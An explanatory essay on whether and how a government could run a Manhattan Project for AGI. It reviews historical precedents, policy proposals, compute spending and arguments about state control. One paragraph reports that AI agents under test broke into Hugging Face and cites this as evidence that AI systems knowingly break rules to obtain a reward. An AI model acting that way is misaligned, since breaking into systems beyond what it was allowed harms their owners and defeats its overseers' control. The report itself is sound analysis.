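# Whether a government could run a Manhattan Project for AGI, and what it would need

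## What is meant by a Manhattan Project for AGI?

A Manhattan Project for AGI would be a government programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years, with the speed and scale of the US effort to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War. AGI is AI that performs at least as well as humans across essentially all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. AI researchers discussed the idea of such a project before policymakers in Washington did. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made it the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*.

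The comparison has since become common. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds nuclear analogies for AI throughout government rhetoric, policy debates and the press. One of her examples is Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, who in February 2025 called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Wright was describing a whole industry's competition with China rather than a single programme with a director and a budget. People who use the phrase have different features of the wartime project in mind.

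### The wartime project

German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, feared that Germany would use the discovery to build a weapon. In August 1939 he drafted a letter warning President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, but little happened at first. Enrico Fermi, who later built the first nuclear reactor, waited months for a grant of $6,000, about $135,000 in today's money. When British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, the American committee ignored their report for months. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, retells this story in *The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

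The Army took charge of the American atomic bomb project in the summer of 1942. Its Corps of Engineers created the Manhattan Engineer District, named after the borough where it had its first offices. In September, command went to Leslie Groves, who had just overseen the building of the Pentagon. His officers bought land and moved the families who lived on it. Workers enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and made plutonium at Hanford, Washington, while physicists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer designed the weapons at Los Alamos, New Mexico. In mid-1944 the project employed nearly 130,000 people, most of them in construction, and few knew what they were making. Congress also approved the money largely without knowing what it was for. The project cost about $2 billion at the prices of the time. The great majority of that paid for plants and the uranium and plutonium they produced, and far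 less went to Los Alamos.

Much of that expense came from trying several methods at once. Uranium-235, the form of uranium a bomb needs, makes up less than one per cent of the natural metal, and in 1942 nobody knew which way of separating it would work on an industrial scale. Groves therefore built an electromagnetic plant and a gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, added a thermal-diffusion plant in 1944, and had reactors built at Hanford to make plutonium, a different bomb material. No single Oak Ridge plant could have separated enough uranium-235 in time, and the engineers fed the product of one into another. At Los Alamos, the simplest design for a plutonium bomb proved unworkable in 1944, and the physicists turned to implosion, a harder design that some of them had been studying on the side. They tested it in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, less than three years after Groves took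 command. American bombers dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over at the start of 1947.

Private firms did much of this work. DuPont built and ran Hanford, Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California held the contract for Los Alamos. The Army set the tasks, controlled the sites and decided who could talk to whom.

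### What an AGI project would be making

The companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Each model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. In a training run, a large cluster of specialised chips processes text, images and other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs, a process that takes months in a large run.

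Compute is the computing capacity such a project would use, and engineers measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A machine doing a billion operations a second would need more than 600 million years to do that many.

The finished product of an AGI project would be a file of model weights, and anyone who copied it would need only enough chips to run the model. Bomb secrets were less useful on their own, because the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and make its own plutonium after its agents got designs out of Los Alamos.

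AI researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that greatly surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task, which goes well beyond AGI. An executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, gave the word a second meaning in Washington. In it, President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they would have written "artificial intelligence". The order, whose text the *Hindustan Times* printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies the new name to everything that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. A federal "Super Intelligence" programme may therefore involve only quite modest AI.

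### From a prediction to a recommendation

Aschenbrenner's essays did much to popularize the comparison. He wrote that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project", and he insisted that this was a forecast and only secondarily a wish. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, the leading labs to merge, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location. The period he named is only now beginning. His reasons mostly concern espionage and who should command such a powerful technology.

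The Commission's report came five months after the essays. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. The Commission can make recommendations but has no money to spend. All twelve members approved the report, and they named ten of its recommendations as the most important. The first is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI.

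The proposal's text is well under two hundred words long and names two specific actions. It recommends that Congress give the executive branch broad authority, and matching funding, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommends that the secretary of defense give a "DX rating" to items in the AI supply chain. DX is the highest grade in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules by which the US government moves its own orders to the front of a supplier's queue. This is the proposal's most literal borrowing from the 1940s, since, as Berg and Ho point out, the Manhattan Project used a similar priority rating, AAA.

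The commissioners did not specify a budget, director, site or deadline. Nor did they say whether the work should be secret or whether the labs would keep competing during the project. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to run through contracts with AI companies, and added, "We sort of left that to the executive branch". He also noted that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had worked through contracts with industry. But the use of contracts leaves open how much control the government would have, since DuPont worked under contract on the Manhattan Project and still built what Groves told it to build.

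The goal is unclear. The Commission defines AGI as "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and adds that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, correctly objects that these are two different things. The first is AGI in the usual sense, while the second is close to superintelligence, and a programme could reach the first and still be years from the second. Obsolete also found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the Commission's 793-page report, all in passages recommending the race. If that count is right, the commissioners never connect their long account of Chinese chips, subsidies and military AI to their leading proposal.

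A year later, in November 2025, the Commission's top recommendation was instead a new federal body for economic statecraft, as The Tribune reported in *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

### Filling in the design

Others have tried to say what the Commission did not. Arden Berg and Anson Ho, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, proposed a working definition with three features:

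1. The US government initiates the project.
2. It consolidates the private sector's AI resources, such as compute.
3. Total investment in compute reaches a share of US gross domestic product like that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo in its peak year (0.4 and 0.8 per cent, by their figures).

They wanted to estimate how much compute the project could gather, and said they were neither recommending nor predicting it. They left open how secret it would be and how much it would rely on private companies.

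Spending is the weakest of the three marks of a national project. Berg and Ho extrapolated the revenue that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, earns from American companies, and found that it was already heading for sums of this order without any government programme. Pooling compute is a better test. They estimate that putting the country's AI compute under one organisation would give it four or five times as much as the largest single project has, even if nothing else changed.

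Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, support a very large programme but reject the Manhattan Project as its model. Matt Chessen is a former US diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They argue that the Manhattan Project was classified, led by the military and aimed at a single use, whereas AI has many uses and will benefit a country only if people trust it enough to adopt it. Apollo, by contrast, was public and civilian-led, and its technologies found both civilian and military buyers. They want a programme that funds safety research, approaches to AGI that companies neglect, national stores of data, new power stations, AI education, and offices that help small businesses use AI. Much of this is meant to spread AI through the economy, and a government could do most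 of it without training its own model.

### From customer to secret laboratory

These proposals have little in common beyond the name. They can be set out by how much the state takes into its own hands.

In the mildest version, the government is a customer. It pays for models or data centres, and the companies still decide what to build. Multiyear contracts of the kind the Commission asked for could amount to no more than this. Governments could do this, since they already buy from technology companies all the time.

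Coordination requires more of both sides. Officials would set a common goal, hand out priority ratings and perhaps broker a joint venture, while the labs kept their owners and staff. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects an arrangement that looks like this. He compares it to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and imagines a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government, with the labs agreeing to merge more or less "voluntarily". The quotation marks are his, and they suggest that the labs would have little real choice. A merger that a company cannot refuse is forced pooling, in which the state puts rival firms' chips, researchers and model weights under one direction, with or without the firms' consent. Berg and Ho include consolidation in their definition, but they do not explain how a government would achieve it if the owners refused.

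Another version is a secret state laboratory, where researchers under government control build AGI at a site whose purpose the public does not know. This is probably what most people picture when they hear the phrase, but it has the least support of any version in the proposals. The Commission did not ask for it. Aschenbrenner comes closest, with a few hundred researchers at a secure location, but he also describes Congress approving trillions of dollars, which would be hard to keep secret.

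How plausible an AGI project is depends on which of these versions is meant. A government acting as a customer needs a budget. A government acting as a coordinator needs companies that want to cooperate, or at least expect some profit from it. Forced pooling needs legal powers that would hold up in court and a way to keep researchers who never chose to work for the government. A secret laboratory on the scale of the Manhattan Project needs money, chips and people in the same quantities, and also has to hide them. Secrecy is not limited to the last version. Air forces have bought classified aircraft from private manufacturers for decades, and a government could buy a classified model in the same way. Heavy public spending on AI is therefore poor evidence of a coming takeover of the labs, and even poorer evidence of a hidden one.

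A project can, however, change from one version to another. In early 1940 the US government gave Fermi's experiments rather little money. By the end of 1943 it had moved whole communities off their land and was building factories whose purpose it kept secret from the construction workers.

Some versions of the scenario also give the project a quantum computer, which calculates with quantum states instead of ordinary bits. That is a separate claim, and the Commission's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) contains a separate recommendation on quantum technology.

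## Can money and urgency speed up AGI as they sped up the bomb?

Every version of a national project assumes that a government can get AGI sooner by spending more. This was true of the bomb in 1942 but would not have been ten years earlier. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) builds a theory on that difference. It argues that if the US government had set out in 1932 to find military uses for nuclear physics, it could have spent 4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), or even 40 per cent, and probably still have had no bomb by 1935. Physicists discovered the neutron only in 1932 and did not split uranium until 1938, so officials would not have known what to buy. By 1942 physicists had broken much of the problem into pieces, such as enriching uranium and making plutonium, and Groves could give each piece a team and a budget.

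Levin and Maas call this property a problem's surface area, meaning how far people can divide the problem into parts and work on them all at once. When the surface area is small, each insight depends on the one before, and a thousand extra scientists mostly wait for the next one. The larger the surface area, the more progress money can buy. They use "runway" for the stage at which the main theoretical questions have answers and massive funding could get the job finished within a few years. They suggest that a sprint from that stage should shorten a path of more than a decade to about three and a half years, the time the Manhattan Project took, or at most to the eight years Apollo took.

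Suppose AGI would take twelve years at ordinary funding, and five of those years consist of steps that must be done in sequence. An unlimited budget could shorten the other seven years to almost nothing, but the project would still take five years. If only one year of the work had to be done in sequence, the project might take little more than a year with the same budget.

### Short of the runway, on it, or without one

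In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AI was most likely approaching a runway but had not reached it. On this view, current methods are making real progress, but human-level thought also depends on basic mechanisms that nobody has found yet. A crash programme that began too soon would waste most of its money.

They also allowed that the runway might already have begun. If bigger models, more data and more compute were enough, an idea they associated with OpenAI, then the theory was finished and the rest only needed funding. AGI might then come at the level of "GPT-5 or GPT-12". OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and few people considered it AGI, but that rules out only the earliest end of their range.

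In their remaining scenario there is no runway. Hardware and software accumulate until one discovery, perhaps in mathematics or neuroscience, makes AGI possible on existing machines. Nobody knows what to fund until that discovery is made, and by then there is little left to pay for. Levin and Maas doubted this scenario because the closest precedents they could think of (the bomb, the Moon landings, the Human Genome Project, the Large Hadron Collider) all took large-scale engineering. That argument is weak because their precedents are all famous large projects, which naturally needed a lot of engineering. Public-key cryptography, which a handful of people worked out on paper, would support the scenario instead.

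### Two programmes that began too early

Governments have misjudged this before. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason and converse in ordinary language. The ministry borrowed engineers from the big electronics firms, put them in a new institute in Tokyo, and spent roughly 50 billion yen. The engineers bet on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine draws the conclusions, and they built special parallel computers to do this quickly. But ordinary commercial machines improved so fast that the special ones lost their advantage, and drawing conclusions faster turned out not to be the hard part of intelligence. The ministry ended the project in the 1990s and gave its software away.

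DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and presented it to Congress partly as an answer to Japan. The initiative spent about $100 million a year until 1993, according to Levin and Maas, who describe its aim as what people would now call AGI. That slightly overstates its ambition, since its main demonstration projects were a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for pilots and a battle-planning system for the Navy. Levin and Maas think DARPA had only a primitive idea of what AGI would require and wrongly believed it was close enough that money and effort would be sufficient to build it.

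Both agencies had roadmaps. DARPA's planners charted when machine vision, speech recognition and rule-based reasoning would reach the required standard. A government can therefore list sub-problems in detail and still choose the wrong ones.

Both programmes were also small ($100 million was about 0.002 per cent of US GDP in the mid-1980s), so neither shows what a full-scale sprint would have achieved. But more money probably wouldn't have made them succeed, because the fastest supercomputer of 1985 did about two billion operations a second, far too few to train anything like GPT-4.

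Levin and Maas accept that states may repeat the mistake, and their account of the incentives suggests why. Once officials believe there is a runway to AGI, they may reason that "if we can sprint to AGI, so can the other side", and start at once even if they are unsure that the science is ready. A rival's programme then becomes a reason to start one's own, whether or not the rival knows what it is doing. The US response to Japan in 1983 was an inexpensive example of this.

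### Signs of a runway in late 2026

Levin and Maas list six kinds of evidence to help outsiders judge how close AI is to this stage. They admit that the list is rough, and they wrote it when GPT-3, the most startling model of the day, cost an estimated $12 million to train.

They would first look for sub-problems that together add up to AGI. Anthropic came close to publishing such a plan on 26 October 2026, when it filed the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) identifies the core business plan as "closing the loop", which means getting AI to do the research that produces better AI. By his reading, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The plan is rather thin as a roadmap because it doesn't list the problems that remain, as Groves's engineers could. Anthropic hopes to build a system that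 will solve them.

A roadmap also needs a clear goal. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a Congressional Research Service study, compares the first two projects with the energy research that the US government funded after the 1973 oil embargo. President Carter called the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war", and from 1975 to 1980 the energy programmes received an average of $7 billion a year at 2008 prices, the same as Apollo's annual average. Yet people generally regard them as less successful. Stine points out that the bomb and the Moon landing were single goals with the government as the customer, while the energy researchers had to make supplies more diverse, cleaner and commercially viable, and these aims sometimes conflicted. AGI falls somewhere in between. It is one goal, but definitions vary, and no single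 test would show that it had been achieved, as the explosion in New Mexico did for the bomb.

The next sign is a known relation between what a project puts in and what it gets out, which economists call a production function. AI researchers have one, and the planners of the 1980s did not. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how a language model's error in predicting the next word falls as its makers use more compute. They found that the error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the compute, provided that data and model size grow to match. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the error by about 11 per cent. A lab can use such a curve to predict roughly what its next large model will score before paying for it.

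But nobody knows what level of error would amount to AGI, or whether any level would. The director of a crash programme could forecast the next model's error without knowing how many more models AGI would take. This may matter less than it seems, since Groves did not know his costs either, though his physicists were sure that enough uranium-235 would explode. According to Stine, the first estimate for the bomb was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the final cost was about fifteen times that.

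Levin and Maas also look at capital intensity, because a government can buy twice as many machines, but doubling its scientists may not double their discoveries. By this measure, the field has moved a long way towards a runway. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. The comparable figure a year earlier was $1.2 billion. Most of this lab's research budget now goes to machines.

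Groves paid for several physically different ways to make bomb material, so that if one failed, the others could still work. The number of competing AI labs is weaker evidence of parallel approaches than it seems, because the frontier labs mostly train the same kind of system, a large neural network that learns from text and then practises tasks. If that approach has a limit, they will all reach it. Chessen and Martell reject the wartime model, but their proposal that Washington should fund the approaches companies neglect would make a national project more like the wartime one in this respect.

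Feedback is fast in some fields and slow in others. A computer can run a program's tests or check a formal proof in seconds, so a model can practise such tasks many thousands of times. Labs also learn quickly from their customers. Anthropic went from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5.5 in well under a year. Users disliked versions 4.7, 4.8 and 5, as Mowshowitz notes, and the company said that 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40 per cent. Feedback takes much longer when the task is to run a business for a year or follow patients through a drug trial. AGI would have to do that kind of work too, and Levin and Maas warn that any sub-problem that needs long training in the physical world limits the speed of the whole project.

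### Doubts about language models, and steps that cannot overlap

Some prominent researchers believe that the labs' current approach will not lead to AGI. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and long led AI research at Meta, argues that systems trained mainly on text do not acquire a working model of the physical world or the ability to plan in it, and that human-level AI will need a different design. If he is right, a government that pooled the country's chips to train a larger language model would be repeating DARPA's mistake at enormous cost. The best reply is that these models have kept acquiring skills that critics thought were out of reach. Their sales are weaker evidence. Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times that of a year earlier, shows that businesses find the models useful, but a tool can be very useful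 to programmers without being general.

Researchers surveyed about AI timelines have also tended to give late dates. When Levin and Maas wrote, a large proportion of the field expected AI to outperform humans at many or all tasks within four or five decades. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers, whose combined answers gave an even chance that machines would beat humans at every task by 2047. That was thirteen years sooner than in a similar survey a year earlier. But when asked when machines could take over every occupation, which is nearly the same question, the researchers gave an even chance by 2116, almost seventy years later. Neither date is a sound basis for planning, and the survey is now three years old. Still, researchers who knew what steps remained would be unlikely to have answered this way.

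Even a project with the right design would have steps that must be done one after another, however much money it spent. Berg and Ho estimate that a national project could train a model with about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by the end of 2027, but they warn that before a lab commits months of computer time to a very large run, its engineers make a series of smaller ones to learn how the system behaves at each size and to find faults. Berg and Ho call some of these "derisking runs". Each takes time, and its results shape the next. They suggest this is partly why GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, took longer to train and needed far more human effort than expected.

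There were other kinds of delay in the autumn of 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for the year by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Microsoft had the money but could not spend it on time. Anthropic put off training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. A government could perhaps use the Commission's DX rating to get equipment ahead of other buyers. Speeding up the security work would be harder, since a state project would be an even more attractive target for spies.

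### Who can pay for a sprint

The sixth sign is how well-informed people behave, especially with money. In 2020 Levin and Maas took this behaviour as evidence against a runway, because no AI lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year. Yet Amazon, Alphabet, Intel, Microsoft and Apple each had a research budget of more than $10 billion and could have paid for more if anyone had made a convincing case.

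That evidence has since reversed. Anthropic alone has raised $141 billion, by Mowshowitz's count, and its share sale could raise up to $100 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. The company also has agreements for chips, data centres and computing power worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, according to a *New York Times* tally cited by The Indian Express, though some are conditional and the final bill may be lower.

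By the reasoning of 2020, this spending suggests that the runway has begun, but it is weaker evidence than the lack of spending was in 2020. Investors who withheld money then probably didn't know of a roadmap to AGI, whereas investors who provide it in 2026 may only want a share of a fast-growing software business. Anthropic says that its customers want more computing capacity than it can supply, so it would be buying chips even if AGI were fifty years away. Well-informed people can also spend freely on a mistake, as they did on the Fifth Generation project.

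Levin and Maas would also watch for governments that suddenly become more nationalistic about AI or put opaque funding into partnerships with companies. In October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead. The talks between officials and AI companies that iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) describes concerned internal safety teams, outside auditors and an oversight committee, none of which would build a model. So the force may not be the start of a Manhattan Project, even though an intelligence chief leads it.

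A sprint on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo would cost about $122 billion in its most expensive year, or 0.4 per cent of today's GDP. Levin and Maas put the peak of both projects at that share of GDP, which came to about $80 billion a year in 2020. Berg and Ho give the same share for the Manhattan Project but 0.8 per cent for Apollo, or $244 billion today. Stine's figures for the Congressional Research Service support the lower number for Apollo. Stine calculates that the $3.0 billion Apollo received from NASA's $4.5 billion budget in 1966 was 0.4 per cent of GDP. Berg and Ho measured the whole of NASA, but even that comes to only about 0.6 per cent on Stine's numbers, so they presumably used a larger total for the agency's budget.

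Private spending is already far above that. At the end of October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected their combined capital spending for the year to be $720 billion to $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald, who thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, plans to spend $278 billion on them in 2027, according to a *Financial Times* figure cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The table compares these sums with a GDP of about $30.5 trillion, which Berg and Ho's figures imply. The rows overlap because Anthropic rents much of its capacity from the big cloud companies.

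| Spending in one year | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak, scaled to today (Stine; Berg and Ho) | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| Capital spending of four companies, 2026 (Fitzgerald) | $720–740 billion | about 2.4% |
| SpaceX's plan for Colossus, 2027 (Finance.ua) | $278 billion | about 0.9% |
| Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use, first half of 2026 doubled (Tom's Hardware) | $12 billion | about 0.04% |

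The four companies are thus investing about six times the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy. Most of this is not AGI research. Amazon's total includes its warehouses and delivery network, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it invested in the third quarter. Google spends roughly 35 per cent of its infrastructure budget on data centres, which it expects to use for between seven and forty years. The servers inside them run search, advertising, ordinary business software and chatbots as well as experiments. The published totals do not separate these uses, but if one dollar in six went towards AGI, the four companies together would match the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy.

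This means part of Levin and Maas's argument no longer holds. They defined a sprint as a project with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing ones, and called that "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". Ten times Anthropic's current research compute would cost about $120 billion a year, which is almost exactly the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project, and SpaceX intends to spend more than twice that on its own data centres. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest supply deals would average $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, although customers will use part of it. A hundredfold increase would cost $1.2 trillion a year, which no company can yet pay. So a tenfold sprint no longer needs a government, and private firms may already be running several.

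The US government spends far less than the four companies. About fifteen federal agencies have committed just over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to speed up science with AI. The four companies invest that much in a little over two days. The programme's director, Darío Gil, describes it as "limited by funding" in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

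Private funding depends on investors' patience in a way that wartime funding did not. By Fitzgerald's figures, the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that they lost about $900 billion in market value in a single day after announcing their third-quarter results, and that Alphabet and Meta now want to raise $85 billion and $95 billion from investors. If those investors lose patience, the companies will have to slow down, even if their engineers think AGI is close. A government that believed more spending would bring AGI closer could keep paying through a slump, and could pool what rival companies now buy separately. In February 1944, Stine recounts, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque.

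## Why would a government take over AGI development, and why might it not?

Lack of private money is no longer a good reason for a government to step in, since companies can fund a rapid tenfold scale-up themselves. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects officials to step in out of fear, and calls it "an insane proposition" that Washington would let a start-up develop superintelligence.

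### From evidence to alarm

Aschenbrenner thinks American officials will respond to AI as they did to Covid in the spring of 2020, when they ignored an exponential trend until the crisis was close and then acted on a huge scale. At the start of March, the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP.

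Many physicists doubted that an atomic bomb was possible until experiments convinced them, and the government acted once most of them had changed their minds. Aschenbrenner expected evidence to persuade scientists, executives and officials to take AGI seriously in a similar way, as AI earned the big technology firms more than $100 billion a year, around 2025 or 2026, and then automated software engineering and other office work by 2027 or 2028. He also expected a frightening demonstration at some point, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon or hacking critical systems on its own. People in the Pentagon and in closed congressional briefings would start asking whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project, and the question would become urgent if they then discovered Chinese spies inside the leading labs.

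Something close to his demonstration has already happened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the investigations of that attack as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. The US government did not take over OpenAI in response. Perhaps the attack was too small to prompt a takeover, since it hit a technology company and not a power grid.

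Aschenbrenner also doubts that any private company could withstand an all-out effort by Chinese intelligence. The labs would need to vet researchers, monitor them constantly, limit their freedom to leave, move them into secure government rooms and post guards at the data centres. He thinks these security needs alone are almost enough to make a government project necessary.

He also wants what he calls a sane chain of command. If superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in the world, whoever runs the company that builds it might be able to overthrow the government. Democracies put their armed forces under elected leaders, who have been restrained for centuries by courts, legislatures and officers who refuse illegal orders. He says the labs' own governance collapsed the first time it was tested. He presumably means OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him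 back within days.

Whoever commands the project would have to make decisions much like those of a war. Aschenbrenner imagines that safety tests on the newest model look ambiguous, and the engineers would like to delay the next training run by three months. Then they receive intelligence that China has stolen the weights and is pressing ahead. A lab that competes with other labs would find it very hard to wait. He isn't confident that a government would decide well either, but he thinks leaving such decisions to start-ups would be worse.

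These reasons call for different amounts of state control. A government can guard a data centre and vet its staff without taking ownership of the company, as it does with defence contractors. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a similar "Light-Touch" arrangement, in which officials help with security and executives still decide what to build. Only the argument about command requires the state to make those decisions. The pandemic vaccine effort also suggests that less control can be enough. The US government paid for research and factories and ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance, without nationalising drug companies.

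A takeover might not spread out the power that worries Aschenbrenner, either. Gibbons notes that the American president alone can order a nuclear launch. Most Americans are uncomfortable with this, according to polling she cites, and some members of Congress have introduced a bill to limit it. She sees the nuclear comparison as a useful warning against giving one person so much responsibility. Moving decisions about AGI from a chief executive to a president would still leave them with one person, though voters can remove a president.

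She argues that the comparison misleads about how the harm happens. A president who launches missiles kills people directly, within half an hour, whereas the head of an AI company releases a model to the public and the damage comes later, when some users use it for hacking or making pathogens. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Dealing with millions of users would therefore require an institution closer to a drug regulator than to a chain of command designed for one catastrophic order.

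### Hacking and weapons as reasons of their own

Officials who don't believe in AGI could still want control of AI for security reasons. A model that can shut down a power grid is a threat even if it is bad at most other work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which hackers make digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, causing surges that burn out transformers, some of which take years to replace. Utilities often run old software that they cannot update without stopping the service, which makes it hard to fix every flaw, and an attacker needs only one. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI and now leads AI work at Meta.

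They have a similar fear about disease. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with sarin gas on the Tokyo subway, even though its members had limited expertise. A group like that might do far more harm with an AI system that could design a pathogen and explain how to make it. By early 2025 some systems without safeguards were outscoring experts on virology tests, although a high test score does not guarantee success in a laboratory.

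Armed forces would also want some of these abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI that could find submarines in the open ocean, track mobile missile launchers, or stop every incoming missile. Any of these could leave a nuclear power unable to strike back after an attack. But James Fearon, a political scientist whose work Rendall and colleagues discuss, argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures.

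This is a good argument for state involvement but a weaker one for state ownership. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want governments to keep track of AI chips, keep model weights away from terrorists and make companies build in safeguards. Governments handle dangerous pathogens in roughly this way, letting universities and private laboratories work with them under licence and inspection. The argument supports a takeover only if a capability is too dangerous for any company to hold, or so valuable in war that the state wants nobody else to have it.

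### A bomb or a kind of electricity?

Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, answered Aschenbrenner about a month after the essays came out. He accepted that investment in AI would grow enormously, enough to produce AGI, and that AGI would be essential to military competition. But he denied that a government takeover follows from this. Tanks, missiles and the factories that make them all depend on electricity, yet no government ran a Manhattan Project for it. Private firms developed and spread it. Steel, explosives and computing are similar. Governments buy them but are often not the largest customer.

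Computing is a less clear-cut example than the others because the Pentagon and NASA bought most of the first integrated circuits, though private companies made them.

Tabarrok argues that a government can keep its advantage by guarding the last few steps of production. A country with electricity and jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the right engineers and blueprints, so the US government can leave power stations in private hands and keep the blueprints secret. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state oversees almost the whole production chain, from raw material to finished device.

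One of Aschenbrenner's own examples supports Tabarrok. Aschenbrenner notes in *Situational Awareness* that the B-29 bomber was the most expensive American research and development project of the Second World War, costing more than the atomic bomb. Boeing designed and built it in partnership with the military, and later used its experience with military aircraft to develop the 707 airliner. Judging by the price, the government wanted the B-29 at least as much as the bomb, but it did not have to take over Boeing to get it.

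Governments have sometimes taken over general inputs too. President Wilson put the American railways under federal control at the end of 1917, although they had no secrets to protect, because the separate companies could not untangle the wartime traffic. The government ran them until 1920. An administration might pool AI compute for a similar reason if it decided that rival labs were wasting chips by training very similar models.

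Which comparison fits AGI depends on how much work it takes to turn a trained model into something a general can use. Tabarrok cites Aschenbrenner's report that GPT-4 alone solved about 2 per cent of the problems in a test of real software repairs, while Devin, a coding agent that adds tools and procedures to a model, solved 14 to 23 per cent. If a raw model is that limited, an army could buy it as it buys electricity, add its own data, tools and plans, and keep only those additions secret.

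But the tools were much cheaper to build than the model. A small company made Devin, whereas a frontier model needs an enormous cluster of chips. A rival that stole the weights could probably add its own tools, so guarding only the tools would offer little protection. In this respect a trained model is more like enriched uranium than electricity, because it is hard to make but can be stolen and put to use.

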